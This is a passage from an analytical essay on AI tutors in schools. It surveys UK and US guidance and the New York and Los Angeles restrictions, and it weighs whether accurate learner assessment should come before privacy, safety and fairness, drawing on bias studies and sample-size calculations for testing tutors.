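The department also wants to prevent pupils from leaving their thinking to the AI. A tutor should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work for them. These rules could also improve assessment, because the tutor would have more answers that pupils gave without help.

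The standards are vague about accuracy. Companies should have "robust and transparent evidence" for their claims, including any claim that their marking is accurate. They should also test products with a realistic range of users and make sure they "consistently perform as intended". The department also counts "unjustified confidence" as manipulation, which could apply to a tutor that firmly tells a pupil that a correct answer is wrong.

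But the department does not specify how a company should measure marking errors or mastery estimates, or how many errors are too many. It lists automated marking among eight uses of AI in education without setting an accuracy standard for it. It says developers should publish a plan for monitoring effects on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure, but this does not set a standard for the accuracy of individual judgements either.

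In 2026 the Department for Education consulted on a scheme to certify that education technology and AI products are safe. The education minister Olivia Bailey said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026) that safety was the top priority in decisions about AI in education.

### US federal guidance

US federal guidance on AI tutors has mostly encouraged schools to use them. In a July 2025 letter, the U.S. Department of Education told schools and other grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI-enhanced tutoring, and stressed privacy and parental involvement. Dowd's *Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds to Improve Education Outcomes* lists the letter's five principles, which do not include accuracy: AI should be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent and explainable, and protective of data.

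In April 2026, the US Department of Education made AI a priority it can use when awarding existing competitive grants. Bailey (2026) stresses in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that this priority is not a regulation or a mandate.

In August 2026, a letter from the Department of Education advised states and districts to judge products by what pupils learn instead of by screen time alone, according to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026). The letter said they should look for randomised trials with positive results when they buy or renew a product. It also said companies should publish independent evaluations where feasible and be open about their products' performance and limitations.

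Few LLM tutors could meet that standard today, because good trials are rare and several have found little or no benefit. Meeting it would also not show that a tutor assesses pupils accurately, since a tutor can raise average scores while misjudging many pupils. Information about a product's performance could include marking errors, but the department did not list them among the things companies should report.

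The letter has no legal force and leaves decisions to states and communities (Klein, 2026, *It's About Quality Tech Use, Not Screen Time*). It also mentions contracts that tie part of a company's payment to results such as better learning. Such contracts would give companies a financial reason to improve their tutors, though a company might find it easier to increase use than to fix its tutor's judgements.

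The Education Department has meanwhile reduced its guidance on fairness. In early December 2026 it withdrew 118 guidance documents, according to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026). *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that they included a Biden-era document on AI bias in schools. Federal laws against discrimination still apply, but schools have lost an explanation of how those laws might apply to AI.

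### Restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

New York City's school AI restriction, announced on 2 September 2026, covers nearly 600,000 pupils, from preschool to grade 8, for one school year. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) lists exceptions for assistive technology and for pupils learning English. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), the restriction includes tutors that respond to prompts, and officials said they were turning off AI features in 38 programs schools already used.

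The ban on pupils' use applies only to generative AI. Schools could presumably keep an older maths program that chooses exercises by knowledge tracing, within the city's limits on screen time, but pupils could not use an LLM tutor, however accurate it was.

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows up to 50,000 high school students to take part in five supervised pilots. One uses Edia, a maths program that coaches students step by step, for 20 minutes a week in class. The city chose the pilot tools partly for privacy and security, and partly because students still do their own thinking. The note also forbids staff to use AI for grading, placement or promotion. This ban avoids the most serious consequences of a wrong assessment, but Edia still has to assess students' steps well to coach them.

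The mayor's office has announced a review of all school technology that would include evidence of "instructional impact", but the city's approval process currently covers only privacy and security, according to New York City Public Schools, which is still developing ways to assess bias and teaching effectiveness. The school system is also planning a "limited evaluation" of the pilots, and an advisory group is due to make recommendations in April 2027.

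Senior administrators in Los Angeles went further and barred all students from using generative AI on district devices. The school board did not vote on the ban, and some members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Teachers can still use AI, and the district has no policy yet for students' own devices. Students aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship (K-12 Dive, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026).

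The Los Angeles restriction will remain while the district reviews how AI is used in teaching and what safeguards it needs. Local campaigners had argued that AI had not been shown to be safe or to improve learning, but the district has not said what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction. A committee is due to recommend rules by the end of the school year. It could ask companies how often their tutors mark work wrongly or misjudge what students have mastered. Neither district has yet made providing these error rates a condition of use.

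## Should reliable assessment come before other responsible AI requirements?

None of these authorities puts accurate assessment ahead of privacy, safety and fairness. Hooshyar and colleagues put it first, at least as a "baseline requirement" for tutors. They are largely right about tutors that decide what a pupil studies next. But accurate assessment can't make up for failures in safety, privacy or fairness, and some tools need much less of it than others.

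### The argument

The argument in their 2025 paper has five steps:

1. Responsible AI makes ethical and reliable decisions, explains them and protects privacy.
2. Tutoring means adapting to the pupil.
3. A tutor can adapt well only if it assesses the pupil's knowledge accurately and stably as the pupil works.
4. Accurate and stable assessment is therefore a baseline requirement for any tutor.
5. A tutor without it is "fundamentally less responsible", however ethically people use it later.

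Hooshyar and colleagues credit the definition in step 1 to Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. That review covered 254 papers and found only five that explicitly defined responsible AI, so it proposed its own definition. Under that definition, AI should be human-centred, earn trust through ethical decisions, explain those decisions and keep data private and secure. The decisions should also be fair, accountable and unbiased, among other qualities.

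The definition does not contain the word "reliable". *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) quoted it accurately, but a few months later, the later paper's summary changed "ethical" decisions to "ethical and reliable" ones. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, by Hooshyar and colleagues, then put the reworded version in quotation marks. This is probably a slip, but their argument depends on the added word.

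Göllner and colleagues list reliability under security and safety. They describe the parts of responsible AI as dependent on each other, and they name security as a prerequisite for privacy. Their definition therefore gives reliability no priority, and the argument has to rest on steps 2 and 3.

Hooshyar and colleagues could have found better support in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It describes validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthy AI and shows them as the base for the other qualities.

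A "baseline requirement" could mean any of three things:

- A tutor cannot be responsible without reliable assessment, although it needs other qualities too.
- Developers should test assessment before they test anything else.
- Reliable assessment outweighs the other requirements, so more of it can make up for less privacy or fairness.

The 2025 paper supports the first two, calling assessment a "prerequisite" and proposing to check it "before engaging with broader responsible AI dimensions". It does not argue that accuracy can compensate for other harms, and its limitations section calls the other requirements essential. But a company with an accurate product could easily use the word "baseline" to suggest that the other requirements matter less.

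### Whether every tutor needs reliable assessment

Some useful tools hardly adapt to the pupil. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why dividing 2x + 4 = 6 by 2 changes the 4. The chatbot has to get the algebra right and explain it clearly, but it doesn't need to estimate the pupil's mastery. A textbook explains the same thing without assessing anybody, and people don't consider textbooks irresponsible for that. VanLehn (1987) noted in *Student Modelling* that researchers had no accepted definition of teaching intelligently, although many tutoring systems inferred a model of the student.

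Hooshyar and colleagues have a good reply, because one passage of their paper limits the requirement for reliable assessment to "any system claiming to be adaptive". A company that advertises personalised teaching therefore can't object that its product only answers questions. If it made no such claim, it would still need to show that its explanations are correct, but not that it can track a pupil's knowledge over a term.

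How accurate an adaptive tutor needs to be depends on how long its mistakes last. Suppose a tutor chooses the wrong hint 20% of the time, and each wrong hint wastes a minute before the tutor tries another. The average loss is 12 seconds per hint. Now suppose the tutor also places pupils in maths groups for a 36-lesson term and misplaces 5% of them. If misplaced pupils learn nothing in those lessons, the average loss is 1.8 lessons per pupil, even though the tutor is right more often about groups than about hints. Human tutors often misjudge what their students believe, but they can still teach well, partly because they can quickly try something else.

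Small errors in assessment do not always correct themselves. Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, point out a feedback loop between a student model and the data it learns from. If a tutor wrongly classes a pupil as having mastered dividing constants, it will stop setting those problems and never collect the mistakes that would have lowered its estimate. An error in a seemingly minor decision, such as moving on from one skill, can therefore last as long as a wrong placement.

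A tutor that decides what a pupil can skip needs reliable assessment, and one that places or grades pupils needs it even more. A tutor that only chooses hints can work with less reliable assessment, as long as it detects when a hint has failed.

### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

Stability is easier to demonstrate than accuracy, and it proves little by itself. Hooshyar and colleagues cite the UK's algorithm for estimating A-level grades, which was systematically biased against certain students and schools. A fixed formula gives a student the same grade every time, so the algorithm was stable despite its bias. They quote the director of Oxford University's education department, who warns that such systems only reproduce past patterns and entrench the inequalities in them.

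People who take automated tests seem to notice this difference. Karjus and colleagues cite research on PTE Academic, an English test that a computer marks entirely. Test-takers valued the consistency of the marking but questioned whether it could capture nuances in their performance.

A high accuracy score can also mislead. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues on three popular datasets, including the 2009 ASSISTments data. In all three, one kind of answer, right or wrong, was much more common than the other. Knowledge tracing models performed substantially worse when Cui and colleagues evaluated them on balanced data, which suggests that the models had partly learned how common right answers were instead of what pupils knew.

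tonybates.ca's *Using learning analytics to predict mastery* (2019) objects to judging mastery from a single test item at all. The post argues that a better test is whether students can apply what they know in different situations. It accepts that a large set of maths problems can do this up to a point, but not in more qualitative subjects.

Hooshyar and colleagues require predictions to be sound and "educationally appropriate" as well as stable. Their experiment did not test for soundness or appropriateness, however, and a tutor could do well on its measures and still treat a pupil's practice at one type of question as an understanding of the topic.

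### Whether to test assessment first

If a tutor has to pass every test, the order of the tests affects only the cost of testing and the risk to pupils during it, not which tutors pass.

Suppose testing whether a tutor assesses students reliably costs $20,000 and half of all tutors fail, while a privacy review costs $2,000 and a fifth fail. If the two results are unrelated, starting with the assessment test costs an average of $21,000 per tutor, because half of the tutors go on to the privacy review. Starting with the privacy review costs $18,000, because four-fifths go on to the assessment test. In this example, the privacy review should come first because it is so much cheaper, even though fewer tutors fail it.

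A developer also can't test assessment properly without settling some privacy and transparency questions. The test needs real pupils' answers, so the developer must have permission to use them and a safe place to keep them. The test also needs a record of the tutor's judgements. NIST points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, private or fair. If an LLM tutor never states its judgement of the pupil, a tester has only its replies to examine.

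The main reason given for starting with assessment is that responsible use depends on responsible development. If a tutor can't track what pupils know, a policy on ethical use won't fix that. This is a good reason to test assessment early, while the developer can still change the design. But the same reasoning applies to privacy, because a company can't easily take back data it has already collected and shared.

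A sensible order would be to check privacy first, then test assessment on stored answers, where mistakes can't hurt anyone. Safety tests can run at the same time, and the tutor should pass all of these checks before any pupil uses it.

### Privacy and child safety

Accuracy cannot compensate for a serious failure in safety or privacy. Suppose a tutor marks 99% of answers correctly but gives dangerous advice to a pupil who mentions self-harm, or leaves a school's chat records open to anyone online. No school should use it, even if its accuracy rose to 99.9%. NIST treats reliability as the base of trustworthiness, but it also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest part and says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention.

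The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, says that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The IT Law Wiki quotes the guidelines as saying that each of these is necessary but not sufficient. A tutor therefore has to both do its job well and comply with the law.

Many conflicts are less extreme. Developers can protect pupils by adding random errors to the data before they train a model, and Göllner and colleagues note that such methods trade precision for privacy. In a simple version, the developer reverses each stored answer with a probability of 10%, so that nobody can be sure a particular pupil got a particular question wrong. The developer can still work out class averages by correcting for the known error rate. But knowledge tracing depends on sequences of answers, and only 59% of five-answer sequences would remain unchanged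 (0.9⁵). If reliability always outweighed privacy, no developer would accept this loss, and any company could justify collecting more data to improve its estimates.

Hooshyar and colleagues reply in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* that a good design can avoid much of the conflict, because adding educational rules to a neural network makes it accurate with less data, easier to explain and better for privacy. Their results support the claim about accuracy with less data, although the test was small. But training on fewer pupils' data doesn't protect the privacy of the pupils who use the tutor, because a learner model still has to keep a record of each one.

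### Fairness and accuracy

Fairness partly means being accurate for every group of pupils. Suppose a tutor marks 1,000 answers, 900 from native speakers of English and 100 from pupils who are still learning it. It marks 92% of the first group's answers correctly and 72% of the second group's. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it marks English learners' answers incorrectly 3.5 times as often as native speakers' answers.

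*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) looks for such gaps in the marking of English essays written by speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays per language. It checks whether a model's marking accuracy depends on the writer's first language, and whether any difference is the same for weaker and stronger writers. It also cites work by Liu, Qi and Lu, who found that a fine-tuned GPT model marked more leniently than people did, especially when the writer's first language was German. A tutor that relied on these lenient marks would move those pupils on too early.

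Accuracy for each group does not guarantee equal treatment, though. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) had six models give feedback on 600 student essays. They told the models that an essay was by John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school, then used embeddings to compare the meaning of the feedback. The feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B changed significantly with the writer's supposed gender, while the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not.

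In the examples Du and colleagues chose, John got suggestions such as "you could have used" and Emily got instructions such as "avoid overly complex sentences". The difference was much smaller in their counts. In a sample of GPT-4o mini's feedback, the measure of language that supports a pupil's independence was 28 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 when the prompt gave no gender. Part of the change in meaning may also be trivial, since greeting a pupil as "John" rather than "Emily" changes the feedback's embedding.

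A second experiment changed the gendered words inside the essays. All six models responded differently when male words became female, but almost none did when female words became male. When the models commented again on 300 unchanged essays as a control, the differences were negligible. Borchers and Shou's similar test lacked this useful check. But some swaps changed more than gender. In one essay, the name of a historical programme changed from "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and a model might reasonably comment on that.

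The evidence that girls get worse feedback is therefore fairly weak, but the study shows why fairness needs its own test. A tutor could mark boys and girls equally accurately while giving one group choices and the other orders, and no measure of marking accuracy would reveal this difference. Cukurova also co-wrote the 2025 paper on learner modelling, which cites the feedback study as a reason to distrust LLMs in education.

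*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) found differences in both assessment and treatment. Five LLM tutors taught maths, physics and chemistry to the same simulated student, with prompts that varied the student's stated gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another model judged whether the tutors recognised mistakes, withheld answers, broke problems into steps, suggested a clear next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone.

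The researchers measured each gap on a scale from 0, where there is no consistent difference between two groups, to 1, where the same group did better on every question that showed a difference. They treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters. The largest average gaps were in physics. When the prompt changed the student's first language, the gap was 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller. More capable tutors were not fairer. The small Llama 3.1 8B was the most consistent, although it responded to names that suggested a gender and ethnicity.

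Training a model to tutor narrowed some gaps but widened others. In physics, the trained version of Qwen2.5 7B had a smaller gap in tone than the original (0.16 versus 0.29) but a larger gap in recognising mistakes (0.21 versus 0.15). Reducing one kind of unfairness may therefore increase another, including unfairness in assessment.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues averaged the size of the gaps and ignored their direction, so random differences don't cancel out. GPT-5 mini answered only 150 physics questions, and with that many questions, a tutor that treated both groups alike would typically score about 0.08 on each measure. Ignoring direction also hides which group got the worse teaching. A difference isn't always unfair, since a pupil who is learning English may benefit from shorter sentences.

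Hooshyar and colleagues could reply that a separate learner model avoids much of this problem. If a program receives only skills and right or wrong answers, a pupil's name or gender can't affect how it responds. This is an advantage, but the answers can still be misleading. If a pupil misreads the English in a question about halving, the learner model will lower its estimate of the pupil's skill at halving. The language model that writes the replies also still receives everything the pupil types.

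### What a usable baseline would specify

A school can't apply a requirement as vague as "accurate and stable assessment". The 2025 paper sets no pass mark, even for DKT's wrong-direction rate of 41%. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. Whoever chooses them should do so before seeing the results, or a company could pick the measures on which its tutor happens to do well.

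The table shows what a baseline could look like for one decision. The numbers are only examples.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Whether to move a pupil on from dividing constants |
| The check | The pupil gets at least four out of five new questions right without help |
| The comparison | A teacher, a rule of three right answers in a row, and BKT, all judging the same pupils |
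| Repeated runs | The decision changes for no more than 2% of pupils when the tutor reads the same record again |
| Calibration | Of the pupils to whom the tutor gives an 80% chance of passing the check, about 80% pass |
| Errors by group | The share of pupils moved on too early, and the share held back too long, in each group |
| Updates | The developer repeats the test before switching to a new language model |
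| Uncertainty | The tutor may answer "not sure" and set another question, and the developer reports how often it does |

The decision comes first because it determines everything else. Passing this test shows that a tutor can judge when to end practice on one skill, but not that it can explain a mistake or choose a maths group.

The check has to include pupils the tutor holds back. If only the pupils who move on take the five questions, the developer will find out how many moved on too early but not how many of the others were ready. The developer could give the questions to a random sample of all pupils when the tutor decides whether they should move on. Some of them should take similar questions in a different form a few weeks later, to show whether they remember what they learned and can apply it to new questions.

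Comparing the tutor with a simple rule, that pupils move on after three right answers, shows whether the tutor's judgement is useful. Suppose the tutor is right about 85% of pupils. Its judgement is useful if the rule is right about 70%, but pointless if the rule is right about 88%. In the second case, the school could still use the language model for explanations and let the rule decide when pupils move on. Even a tutor that beats the rule could be too inaccurate for that decision.

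When a developer runs the same assessment repeatedly, the number of changed decisions matters more than the average change in the estimate. If the tutor moves pupils on when the estimate reaches 80%, a change from 79% to 81% affects what the pupil does next, while a change from 30% to 50% does not. The developer should also repeat the test with changes that should not affect the estimate, such as a different name or a reworded answer.

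Letting a tutor answer "not sure" can prevent many errors, but it can also make the tutor look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tutor would be right in 900 out of 1,000 cases if it always had to decide. If it says "not sure" in 200 cases and is right in 752 of the other 800, its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. This is worthwhile if the 200 pupils only have to answer another question or two. But a tutor could reach 99% by deciding only the easiest cases, so the developer has to report how often it says "not sure" as well as its accuracy. The developer should report both figures separately for each group of pupils, because a tutor that is mostly unsure about pupils who are learning English will give them more tests and less teaching.

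Retesting after an update takes less work than the first test, because the developer can give the new model the same stored records. The most useful cases are those where the old and new models disagree. The developer should still add new cases occasionally, or the tutor may gradually become good at this particular test.

### How many cases a test needs

Many tests are too small to show whether a tutor meets such a baseline. If a tutor's true accuracy is p and the developer wants to estimate it to within a margin E, with the usual 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is

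n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 385 cases. People have to mark each case carefully, since the test can't be better than the answers it uses.

| True accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 70% | 323 | 897 | 8,068 |

If the tutor is right about 90% of the time, a developer needs about 385 cases per group to measure its accuracy to within 3 points, or about 1,925 cases for five groups. Comparing two groups takes more. If the tutor is right 90% of the time for one group and 85% for another, a test needs about 680 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

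A developer needs a large enough sample of wrong answers, because a lenient marker can score well overall by accepting nearly everything. If 30% of pupils' answers are wrong, the developer has to collect about 1,280 answers to get 385 wrong ones.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but answers from the same pupil are not. A tutor that misunderstands a pupil's way of writing fractions will probably do so every time. If each pupil contributes m cases and the correlation between the tutor's errors on them is r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many cases. With ten answers per pupil and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 730 answers from 73 pupils in each group.

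Few schools have 73 pupils who are learning in a second language and studying the same topic. Companies, or school districts working together, would have to run these tests and publish the results by group.
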